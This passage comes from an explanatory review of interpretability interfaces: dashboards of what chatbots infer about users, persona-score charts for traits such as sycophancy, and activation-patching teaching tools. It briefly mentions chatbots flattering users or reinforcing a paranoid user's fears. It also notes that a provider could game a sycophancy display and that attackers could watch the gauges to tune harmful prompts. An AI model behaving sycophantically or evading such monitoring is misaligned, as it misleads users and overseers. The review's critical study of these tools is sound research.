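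The researchers respond to such objections by saying that the study was a design probe, a prototype meant to provoke reactions to an unfamiliar idea and collect suggestions for later versions. (Design probes are unrelated to the probes that read activations.) Open interviews with 19 people were a sensible choice for that purpose, and the study succeeded in identifying problems that a larger experiment with fixed questions might have missed, such as the discomfort of labelling oneself as poor. It is good evidence that educated people who try such a dashboard are interested in it, but weak evidence that the dashboard improves their understanding or gets them better answers.

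Later studies of other tools added some of the missing comparisons. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested a display of persona scores against a control group, and *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared steering sliders with prompting.

### When the display is wrong about the person

TalkTuner's 78 per cent accuracy was measured against the facts about each participant, but the dashboard is supposed to display what the chatbot has encoded about them, which can differ from the facts. Suppose a woman asks what to wear to a wedding, the dashboard displays "male", and the chatbot recommends a tie. The reading is wrong about her, so it counts as an error. But the dashboard was designed for this situation, and the reading correctly explains the advice and shows her what to change.

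Now suppose the dashboard displays "male" while the chatbot recommends dresses. The probe has probably misread the activations, and the display is wrong about both the woman's gender and how the chatbot is treating her. The accuracy figure counts the two cases the same way. So the lower accuracy for women could mean that the dashboard had exposed a fault in the chatbot, which was more likely to mistake women for someone else, as ChatGPT did with Viégas. It could also mean that the dashboard was at fault, because its probes were worse at reading the chatbot's activations when the user was a woman.

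The second explanation is plausible because the probes were trained on language models' imitations of how women, teenagers or poor people write, and these imitations may be stereotyped. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the dashboard raised this concern and recommended that future studies use real conversations.

Users can't tell whether the dashboard's display is accurate by editing it. If a woman changes "male" to "female" and the advice changes, she learns that the control works, but it would have worked whatever the chatbot had encoded about her before. The control also uses a different set of probes from the display, so its success is no evidence that the display is accurate. A better check would be to record the dashboard's readings in many unedited conversations and test whether they predict how the chatbot treats each user. For example, researchers could compare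 the clothing advice given to women whom the dashboard labels as male with the advice given to other women who ask the same question.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) came close to this by examining both activations and answers. It tested three newer chatbots, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, with users whose introductions did or didn't state their demographic group. It trained a probe for each attribute using TalkTuner's unfinished sentence, and added a "no information" category so that the probe didn't have to assign every user to a group. It then followed the conversations for up to six more rounds. The chatbots inferred users' demographic attributes from stereotypical hints, and for some groups these inferences persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. Steering the activations towards the stated identity reduced the problem. For those users, correcting the attribute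 through the dashboard would help in a way that telling the chatbot their identity didn't.

### Later versions and follow-up experiments

Researchers have demonstrated the dashboard in public more often than they have tested it in controlled studies. Viégas presented the idea at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute in November 2023, as Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* reported, and showed the working system at a machine-learning conference in December 2024, in the talk *AI Dashboard Design*. She and Wattenberg demonstrated it again at Harvard in March 2025. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain tried it for an article in *The Atlantic* that May and said in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* that it was weird to watch the dials turn. Weaver describes a version that also displays race, where just mentioning a transistor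 radio might move a user into the "older adult" category.

Zittrain's main concern was who else could see what a chatbot had inferred about its user. A car dealer's chatbot might estimate fairly accurately how much a customer is ready to spend, which would be more useful to the dealer than to the customer. The workshop's participants therefore proposed giving people access to the traits a chatbot has inferred about them, and creating incentives for companies to open their models.

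In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), Viégas and Wattenberg updated their proposal, extending it from monitoring to control, which they thought might matter most for children and other vulnerable users. They noted that someone trying to make a chatbot produce harmful text could watch the gauges to see which prompts were working. They expected the benefits to outweigh this risk, just as a speedometer is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to go faster. They wrote that the question of which internal states would help users, and when, was still "wide open".

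Most follow-up experiments have tested ways to read or change the user model without giving users a dashboard. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, which do a similar job to probes, to extract a model's assumptions about its user from its activations. These assumptions went beyond demographics. For instance, a chatbot might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, which is the simplest alternative to a dashboard. They also worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave when the researchers edited its internals. These results are stronger evidence for a user model than TalkTuner's probe scores, and they suggest that a dashboard could show users something they can't learn by asking.

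Two smaller studies looked at how a user's attributes affect the output. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It*, which tested the small model Llama 3.2 3B, found that steering activations towards a user's true age group made the model better at reporting it, and steering them away made it worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced a model's guess about a user's gender back through individual neurons. The user said they liked lifting heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the gender on an imaginary Wikipedia page about them. The researchers called the dataset relatively contrived because it forced the model to state a guess that would normally stay hidden.

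The signal may be weaker in conversations that weren't written to reveal a user's attributes. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes to predict users' demographic groups from the activations of Gemma and Llama models on two datasets of conversations. The probes did better than both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. A dashboard built on these probes would need to show that uncertainty, or its users could mistake a slight statistical tendency for a firm judgement about who they are.

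## Do displays of predicted traits help people foresee how a chatbot will behave?

TalkTuner displays what a chatbot has encoded about its user. Viégas and Wattenberg had also proposed displaying the chatbot's own state, and researchers at the MIT Media Lab took this up by building a display that predicts traits such as empathy and sycophancy. They designed it for people who customise a chatbot by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot before a conversation. A prompt meant to create a supportive friend can produce a chatbot that agrees with everything, and the person who wrote the prompt usually discovers this only by talking to the chatbot.

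In the first experiment, people who saw the display reported more trust in their chatbot but did not design it differently. In the second, the display brought people's ratings of a chatbot closer to the tool's scores. Neither experiment tested whether people got better at predicting what the chatbot would do.

### How a persona score works

*Neural Transparency*, by Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn, describes the first version, which runs on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. It has eight scales between opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest. To find the direction for empathy, the researchers had another language model write five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt for empathy and one for cold detachment. It also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question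 under every prompt, giving 400 replies. The researchers discarded replies that didn't show the intended trait, then took the difference between the average activations for the empathetic and detached replies, as for a steering vector.

The persona score measures how far the activation at the last token of a new system prompt extends along that direction:

s = a·b / ‖b‖

Here a is the activation, b is the direction and ‖b‖ is its length. The product a·b is a weighted sum like a probe's. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the empathy direction were b = (3, 4), its length would be √(9 + 16) = 5. A prompt with the activation (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, so the tool would predict some empathy. A prompt with the activation (−1, −3) would score (−3 − 12) / 5 = −3, so the tool would predict the opposite.

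Because raw scores had different ranges for different traits, the researchers divided each positive score by the highest they could get from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible, and each negative score by the lowest. If the most empathetic prompt scored 4, a score of 2 becomes "50 per cent empathetic", which doesn't mean that half the chatbot's replies will be empathetic. Users see the results as a ring of wedges that stick out further for stronger traits.

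To validate the scores, the researchers had a language model write 25 system prompts per trait, requesting the trait at five levels. They calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested levels account for. R² was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The scores were therefore less reliable for two of the three traits the researchers included for safety reasons. They also used these prompts to choose which layer to read, which probably makes the R² values a little too high.

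R² here measures how well the scores match the traits requested in the prompt, not the chatbot's replies. A prompt for extreme empathy is full of words about empathy, so a score could follow the wording without predicting the replies. The scores also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and scores were unstable unless the prompt was written in complete, properly punctuated sentences.

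### Designing a supportive chatbot

The 80 participants, recruited online in the United States, each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then rated how strongly they expected it to show each trait. Next, 42 of them saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes and could go back to change the prompt.

People's expectations differed significantly from the persona scores on 11 of 15 traits, after the researchers left out "toxic" because no prompt scored above zero on it. People expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and factual accuracy than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. Karny and his co-authors call this an optimism bias and consider it a strong reason to give people such tools. Some errors don't fit that description. People also expected the chatbot to be slightly more antisocial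 and less respectful than its scores indicated, and their largest error was to underestimate how serious it would be.

A more basic problem is that the study treated the persona scores as the truth. If someone expected honesty and the tool predicted sycophancy, the study counted the person as wrong, although the sycophancy score had only moderate validity and nobody checked the conversation. Participants and the tool may also have used different scales. Someone who rated empathy at 8 out of 10 couldn't have known that the top score represented the most empathetic prompt a language model had been able to write. Expectations and scores were positively correlated on every trait (0.68 for empathy), so people had some idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. They disagreed with the tool mainly about the level. The researchers acknowledge that their conversion of the ratings may have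 made people's expectations look more extreme than they were.

The count of 11 also includes some errors twice, because the traits come in opposite pairs. A person who expects too much humour will usually also expect too little seriousness. The same goes for casual and formal, and for honest and sycophantic.

The published abstract of *Neural Transparency* accurately describes the finding as a misjudgement of "trait activations". Pataranutaporn made a stronger claim in an MIT Media Lab interview, *3 Questions* (2026), saying that people had incorrectly predicted their chatbot's personality on 11 of the 15 traits, but the study did not measure how well people predicted personality.

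This result also cannot show whether the chart helps, because everyone made their predictions before it appeared and never repeated them. The study compares the groups only on what people did afterwards and how they felt about it. The table gives the averages and p-values, and a difference is significant when p is below .05.

| Measure | No chart | Chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .78 |
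| Messages sent | 9.1 | 8.2 | .45 |
| Reached the desired character (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .32 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |

The chart didn't significantly change the chatbots' personalities, as measured by persona scores, or people's confidence that they could predict unintended behaviour. But people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

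The researchers suggest several reasons why the chart had no effect on design. The task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot. People without the chart were already near the top of the satisfaction scale, which supports this explanation. One session may also have been too short for people to learn how wording affects the chart, and participants in both groups complained that ten minutes was not enough. Nothing made people stop and think about the chart either, so the researchers suggest adding reminders to do so or highlighting the words in the prompt that influenced each score.

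The study also had about 40 people per group, so it could reliably detect only fairly large effects. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the number of prompts runs from roughly 0.4 fewer to 0.5 more. Most people barely revised their prompts, so the chart would have had to change an uncommon behaviour to show an effect.

One participant's comment suggests how the chart could be useful. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, but the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing them, and the chatbot then presented false information. One case isn't enough to tell how often such warnings are right, but the tool would need to give correct warnings like this regularly to be useful.

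### A display that updates during the chat

A chatbot's behaviour can drift during a long conversation, so its system prompt may be a poor guide to how it will behave later. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, tested a display that recalculates the trait scores after every message. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and six scales: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

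They also changed the formula. The new score divides by the length of the activation as well as that of the direction:

s = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

In the example above, the activation (2, 1) now scores 10 / (2.24 × 5) = 0.89. Doubling it to (4, 2) would double the old score but not change the new one, which depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction. In a new validation with 100 system prompts per trait, R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Another check compared people's labels of trait levels with the levels the prompts were supposed to express. That check supports the choice of test prompts, but it still doesn't compare the scores with the chatbot's replies.

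In the experiment, 246 participants each completed two sessions. They read system prompts prepared by the researchers instead of writing their own. One prompt created a formal, compliant assistant, and the other a bold role-player willing to adopt any character. Each participant saw both, one per session, in varying order. In each session, they rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes, and rated the traits again.

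Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- The 81 people in the control group again saw only a list of traits and definitions.
- A static group of 85 saw a chart based on the system prompt, which stayed the same throughout the chat.
- A dynamic group of 80 saw a chart that changed after each message, a graph of how each trait had developed, and an alert about the trait that had just changed most.

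This design corrects the first experiment's main omission by having people make predictions with the chart in front of them. The first session also provided a baseline for each person, and all three groups had the same practice. But the second experiment tested whether a chart would change how people rated a chatbot that somebody else had designed, rather than how they designed one themselves, as in the first experiment.

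The main measure was the size of the gap between a person's ratings and the persona scores, after converting both to a scale from −1 to 1:

error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

So the second experiment also scored people against the tool's own readings. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much smaller the error was with a display.

| What people rated | Score used as the truth | Either display compared with none | Dynamic compared with static |
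|---|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour, before the chat | System prompt | 0.49 | Not significant |
| Observed behaviour, after the chat | System prompt | 0.34 | Not significant |
| Observed behaviour, after the chat | Last turn | 0.35 | Not significant |
| Observed behaviour, after the chat | Average of all turns | 0.36 | 0.32 |

All four differences between display and no display were significant. The dynamic display did better than the static one only when the researchers compared ratings with the average of all turns (p = .037). They argue that this comparison fits the task best because they asked people to rate the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but they did not preregister the analysis, and it is one significant result out of four. The displays helped mainly with the role-player, whose scores were harder to guess.

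### What a smaller error means

The largest effect was on expectations before the chat, but people recorded those expectations beside a chart of the same scores that the researchers used to mark their answers. Anyone who copied the chart carefully would have had almost no error. The gain shows that people could read the chart and gave it some weight, which matters for a display aimed at non-specialists, but not that they could foresee the chatbot's behaviour any better.

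The ratings after the chat are more informative, especially when compared with the average of all turns, which neither display showed as a single number. But people could have reduced their error without learning anything about that particular chatbot. Suppose a trait's score is 0.1 and someone rates it −0.8, an error of 0.9. After seeing a chart full of short wedges, they might give a milder rating of −0.3. Their error would fall to 0.4, although their rating would still have the wrong sign.

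One result points towards this explanation. The displays made no significant difference to how often people's final ratings were on the same side of zero as the scores, for example both toxic or both respectful (p = .67). A placebo chart, with scores taken from a different system prompt, would help test this. If it reduced the error as much as the real chart did, people would only have been learning to avoid extreme ratings.

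The results from the first session, when nobody had a chart, raise doubts about the scores themselves. Before the chat, people's average error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-player. Choosing the midpoint for every trait would give an error of about 0.58 if the scores were spread evenly across the scale. After ten minutes of conversation, people agreed with the tool on whether a trait was above or below zero only about 52 per cent of the time, close to chance.

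Karny and colleagues conclude that people are poor judges of chatbots, and that talking to one makes them worse. Measured against the tool's scores for the system prompt, people's error rose during the chat from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. But the error would also rise if people were judging the chatbot sensibly and the tool was wrong, because talking to the chatbot would then move their ratings away from the tool's scores. It would be surprising if people couldn't tell whether a chatbot was romantic or platonic after talking to it for ten minutes.

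One possible fault is that the scale's zero is in the wrong place. Activations tend to share a large component whatever the text. If that component lies partly along the sycophancy direction, ordinary replies will score as somewhat sycophantic, and rescaling the positive and negative scores separately doesn't correct this. The scores could then track changes in a trait well, with a high R², but still put many conversations on the wrong side of zero.

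### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Studies of other trait directions suggest that scores based on activations can predict some aspects of behaviour but not others. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) identified a direction for altruism in the model Qwen 2.5 7B and had the model play economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give to another player. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the model's score along that direction and another model's rating of how altruistic its answers were. This is some evidence that the scores reflect replies as well as prompts. But the scores under selfish instructions were similar to those with no instructions. The model may be selfish by default, or selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism. If a lack of empathy is likewise not simply the reverse of empathy, a single scale from "unempathetic" to "empathetic" could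 be misleading at one end.

Sun and Zhang also found that steering affected what the model wrote differently from what it chose. In a game about making amends, strong steering tripled the model's rated altruism but raised the amount it offered by only 50%. When they steered it with a direction for forgiveness, the model wrote more forgivingly to a partner who had betrayed it, but its choices became less forgiving. A persona score might likewise predict a chatbot's tone better than the advice it gives, and someone designing a chatbot for emotional support needs to know both.

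*Representation Without Control* (2026) provides a stricter test, though of a different property. Its prompts described gains and losses that were either realised or only on paper, and the researchers measured how far the model's activations lay along a direction that separated the two. Across all prompts, an increase of one standard deviation along this direction was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher. When the researchers controlled for other differences between the prompts, the figure fell to 5 francs and was not statistically significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, the correlation between the change in activation and the change in wager was only 0.07. The activations tracked the prompt but did not predict the model's behaviour, a failure that would go undetected in a validation that compares persona scores only with the wording of prompts.

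Sycophancy is particularly worth checking because of a simulation that Karny and colleagues ran before their second experiment, using messages designed to bring out each trait. For the assistant, messages that invited empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but those that invited sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Anyone could tell by reading the replies whether the chatbot stayed about as sycophantic as before or became more sycophantic without the score reflecting it.

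The same method would provide a fair test of the display. Independent raters who hadn't seen the scores could read each conversation and judge how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbot was. Researchers could then compare both the participants' ratings and the persona scores with those judgements. They could do some of this without recruiting new participants, since the first experiment saved every conversation. To test whether looking at activations adds anything, they could give another group of participants predictions from a language model that had only read the system prompt.

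### More trust without better prediction

The first experiment's only significant difference between the groups in the questionnaire was in trust. It was one of ten comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the chart had no effect on any of them and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent

The comparisons weren't fully independent, so this is only a rough guide. Three of them were checks that the groups were alike before the chart appeared, and without those the figure is 30 per cent. The evidence that the chart increased trust is weak, because the group that would later see it already reported slightly more trust before it appeared, and the change in trust from before the chat to afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44).

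In the second experiment, by contrast, trust rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale in the control group but did not rise significantly in the groups with displays. The control group also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points (p = .046). Karny and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the displays prevent overconfidence. But a significant change in one group and no significant change in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. Comparing the changes directly would give better evidence. Together, the two experiments don't show that such displays reliably raise or lower trust.

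A display that raised trust without improving prediction could do harm. Suppose someone in distress asks a sycophantic chatbot whether to cut off contact with their family. A chart with only a small wedge for sycophancy could wrongly reassure them, and the more they trust the chatbot, the more likely they may be to act on its agreement. In the Delft study of loan decisions, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. More trust is an improvement only if the chatbot is trustworthy, and neither experiment measured whether it was.

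*Neural Transparency* takes a more favourable view. People trusted the chatbot more but were no more confident that they could predict it, so the chart may have reassured them by making the process visible, without giving them a false sense of control. On this view, transparency is valuable because it supports informed consent, even if behaviour remains hard to predict. But consent is informed only if the information is correct and people understand it. In the MIT Media Lab interview, Pataranutaporn said that "transparency alone is not enough", since people had appreciated the chart but had not changed their designs.

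Pataranutaporn also hoped that such displays would become as common as nutrition labels. Companies would then have a reason to make their chatbots look good on the displays. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product seem safer, and users could not easily tell.

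## What can people without training learn from tools that trace a prediction?

The displays in the last two sections reduce a model's activations to a few readings about the user or the chatbot. Tracing tools instead show how a model arrives at a single word, and let people change an activation along the way to see whether the word changes. Researchers normally do this by writing code. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) puts two of these techniques, the logit lens and activation patching, into a browser tool for people with no training in machine learning. In a randomised comparison, people who used the tool scored no higher on a test about language models than people who used an existing tutorial, and may have scored lower. But they tried far more prompts of their own.

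### Reading a prediction layer by layer

Suppose a model is completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". To get each token's score, or logit, it multiplies the last layer's activation by a table of weights with one row per token. The logit lens applies the same step at a middle layer:

scores = table × activation at the chosen layer

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and activations of two numbers. The activation is (1, 2) at a middle layer and (3, 1) at the last layer.

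| Token | Its row in the table | Middle layer: score | Middle layer: probability | Last layer: score | Last layer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 3 | 27% | 4 | 79% |
| Rome | (1, −1) | −1 | under 1% | 2 | 11% |
| France | (0, 2) | 4 | 73% | 2 | 11% |

The lens would show "France" halfway through and "Paris" at the end. PatchLens displays such readings as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top reading for "Tower" at layer 20 is "France", and "Paris" is third. Neither word would naturally follow "The Eiffel Tower", so the activation seems to carry information about where the tower is. But the logit lens, like a probe, can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. A later layer may overwrite that information, and the model may rely on other information that never appears among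 the top tokens.

### Moving an activation

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. It takes three runs:

1. The model completes the sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", and the tool saves the activations.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".
3. The model runs the Colosseum sentence again. At layer 20, the tool replaces the activation for "um", the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum", with the saved activation for "Tower". The later layers carry on from there.

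The model now answers "Paris". The prompt still mentions the Colosseum, but the later layers take in the copied activation through attention. In PatchLens, the user copies the activation by dragging a cell from one grid to the other.

The result shows that patching this activation was enough to change this answer. It doesn't show that the model stores the location only there, or that the same layer matters for other landmarks. Researchers therefore run many patches. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory experiments, which patch one component at a time across layers and positions, from confirmatory ones, which patch many at once to test a suspected mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated activations as a control and repeating the test on new prompts.

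A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The copied activation may not suit its new context, or another part of the model may supply the same information. A researcher would try another layer, but a beginner may not be able to tell whether the failure is informative or was caused by a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

### Thirteen philosophers

Before building PatchLens, the researchers ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens through a programming notebook and then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student looking for gender stereotypes wrote a list that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and left the model to supply the word paired with "pilot". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was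 "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

The student was rightly unsure how to draw conclusions about the model's general behaviour from this. "Steward" might reflect a stereotype about women's jobs or just be another word related to aircraft. To find out which, the student would need to test many occupations, including ones that people associate with women. Other students had similar trouble. One produced more graphs than they could read, and several said they wanted to intervene in the model as well as observe it.

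Many of the students had difficulty with the display itself, and ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heat maps. Students were also confused that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, since a chatbot shows only the finished reply. Some students, mainly those who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how models produce text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction. That is plausible, because these students were making competent observations, but the workshop did not include a knowledge test that could confirm it.

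### A comparison with a tutorial

The later experiment compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a tutorial that Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) described. Transformer Explainer runs the small model GPT-2 in the browser and draws its architecture as a flow of tokens through the layers. Users can type their own text and adjust settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token. Transformer Explainer teaches how the parts of a model fit together, while PatchLens focuses on how a particular prediction forms.

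The researchers recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned each to one tool. The analysis covered 32 people who used PatchLens with a guided activity and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions, for example about what text a chatbot takes as input and why it can state falsehoods confidently.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
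|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated ability to explain the material (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

The PatchLens group scored 1.22 points lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The interval includes no difference, and ranges from an advantage of almost three questions for Transformer Explainer to an advantage of about a third of a question for PatchLens. The result isn't significant, but it is evidence against the idea that tracing predictions teaches this material much better than a good tutorial. It doesn't show that the tools are equally good, because with so few people the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.2 questions, or 17 percentage points.

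Even the upper limit of the interval depends on whom the analysis includes. The researchers excluded six people, mostly for changing their answers about their AI background until the screening survey accepted them. Including them reduces the gap to 0.54 points and increases the possible advantage for PatchLens to about one question. By chance, people assigned to Transformer Explainer also started out more interested in learning about AI, which could have helped them on the test, but adjusting for imbalances between the groups left the gap about the same.

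### Was the test to blame?

Lincroft and colleagues attribute the inconclusive result partly to their test. One question asked what changes inside a model when a user includes three labelled film reviews in a prompt. The correct answer was that the reviews become part of the input and the model's weights stay the same. Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights", but the guided activity in PatchLens doesn't, so someone could have learned from PatchLens how examples in a prompt work and still not have recognised the answer.

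This objection is fair, but one question explains only part of the gap. Without that question, the PatchLens group still scored 0.91 points lower out of 12, with a confidence interval from −2.36 to 0.54. The researchers also note that the gap is smaller than the test's typical measurement error for one person, about 1.5 questions. But individual errors largely average out across a group, and the confidence interval already allows for them.

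The researchers also limited the test to material that either tool could teach. This made it fairer to Transformer Explainer but left out what only PatchLens could teach. They didn't ask people to interpret a grid, predict the effect of a patch or decide what a single patch proves. PatchLens users may have learned to do these things, but there is no evidence yet that they did.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding are not enough to show whether they learned from the tool. PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, but they got 57 per cent of the questions right, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. Lincroft and colleagues compare this with the over-trust in explanation tools that Kaur and colleagues found among data scientists. The comparison is tentative, because neither the difference in ratings nor that in scores was statistically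 significant.

### More prompts and less effort

The difference in what people typed is much clearer. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own, including 78 written from scratch. Transformer Explainer users ran 27, and all but one just added words to the tool's default sentence.

PatchLens displays nothing until the user enters a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a worked example, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. The guided activity in PatchLens also suggested that people try their own prompt in every unit. An ordinary chat window with the same suggestions might have produced just as many prompts, so the prompt counts don't show that access to the model's internals made people more curious.

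People often took a question from the activity and changed its subject. One exercise mentions a favourite colour that the user never stated, to show that a model has access only to the prompt. One person turned this into "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Fourteen people made up their own arithmetic patterns after seeing an example. These people understood the exercises at least well enough to adapt them, which the philosophers had found difficult to do systematically. The researchers didn't test whether people drew the right conclusions from the answers.

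PatchLens users also reported significantly less mental demand (p = .009), but this could be because PatchLens covered easier material. Its activity avoids most technical vocabulary, and 9 per cent of its users complained about jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 45 per cent of Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users complained more often about operating the interface. One spent a long time trying to drag cells and didn't think it had ever worked.

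Neither tool was easy to use. Both scored below the usual benchmark of 68 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, with PatchLens averaging 59. An earlier version of PatchLens had scored 52 in a pilot with philosophy students, but the users and setting differed too much to attribute the higher score to the redesign.

### Did either tool teach anything?

The experiment had no test beforehand and no group without a tool, so it can't show whether anyone learned anything. Both groups scored much higher than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but most participants used generative AI several times a week and may have known some of the answers already.

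An earlier experiment provides better evidence for Transformer Explainer. Cho and colleagues randomly assigned people with little knowledge of AI to the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video series, and gave them up to 45 minutes. On a closed-book quiz of seven questions, the 30 people who used the tool answered 73 per cent correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = .021 for each comparison). Transformer Explainer was therefore a strong baseline for PatchLens, which did not outperform it.

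This evidence has weaknesses too. The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, some for spending too little time on the material or the quiz. If the exclusions removed different kinds of people from the blog post group than from the interactive tool group, perhaps because the post was dull, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The p-values also come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the tool is better. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to about .04. The quiz came straight after the session, so it didn't measure how much people remembered a week later.

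The video group's results suggest that self-reports of understanding can be unreliable. Its members rated their understanding about as highly as the people who used Transformer Explainer did, but they scored significantly worse on the quiz. One member rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to having forgotten the details by the time of the quiz.

High scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave 18 computer science undergraduates a tool that combines attribution maps with a diagram of the features behind a prediction. A second language model explains each display in plain words. Average scores on nine comprehension questions ranged from 95 per cent for novices to 100 per cent for experts. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the tool narrowed the gap between novices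 and experts, but the questions may have been easy. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, as a study with a no-tutorial group shows. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) assigned 605 people to an interactive tutorial, a PDF of the same material or no tutorial, on one of four topics. The tutorial on language models let people hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. On that topic, average scores fell in all three groups, but the fall was statistically significant only in the interactive tutorial and PDF groups.

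Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp than topics such as fairness. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have presented the model in an unhelpful way. A simpler explanation is that the second test was harder. People first answered questions about a model that summarises scientific papers, then about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief. People without a tutorial also did worse, which neither a difficult tutorial nor an unhelpful display can explain.

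The fairness results support the same conclusion. Scores rose from 47 to 77 per cent among people with the interactive tutorial, but they also rose from 39 to 75 per cent among people with no tutorial. Across all four topics, final scores did not differ significantly between the three groups after the researchers adjusted for initial scores. The interactive group did score higher than the no-tutorial group on questions about topics that neither had studied. The questions also concerned the risks and proper uses of AI, so even a reliable fall in scores would not have shown that people had a worse understanding of how a language model works.

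Learning how a model works may not make people better at using one. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In one, by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong advice, and made them ignore its correct advice more often. In the other, by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing their questions and judging the answers. Some weeks after using the tool, PatchLens users could take a similar test, deciding which of a chatbot's answers to accept.

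## Do steering sliders give people better results than prompting?

Most of the tools described so far show people something about a model. Steering sliders are meant to get people the output they want, which they can already ask for in words. Two small trials have compared sliders with prompting. In one, a steered chatbot's answers seemed to follow people's preferences more closely, but people were no more satisfied. In the other, people found sliders quicker and less demanding, but nobody checked whether the resulting texts were better.

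### Concept sliders for pathologists

Sliders of this kind are older than today's chatbots. Cai, Reif and colleagues built an image search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019). A pathologist enters a picture of a biopsy and gets similar pictures from past patients, along with their diagnoses. A neural network converts each picture into a list of 128 numbers, and the tool finds the pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the biopsy.

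The pathologists wanted to control which kind of similarity the search used in a particular case. So two of them labelled 100 pictures for features such as fused glands, which help distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. A simple classifier trained on these labels gave a direction for each feature, as a probe's weights do. Moving a slider adds a multiple of that direction to the numbers for the biopsy, as steering does with activations, and the tool searches again with the new numbers.

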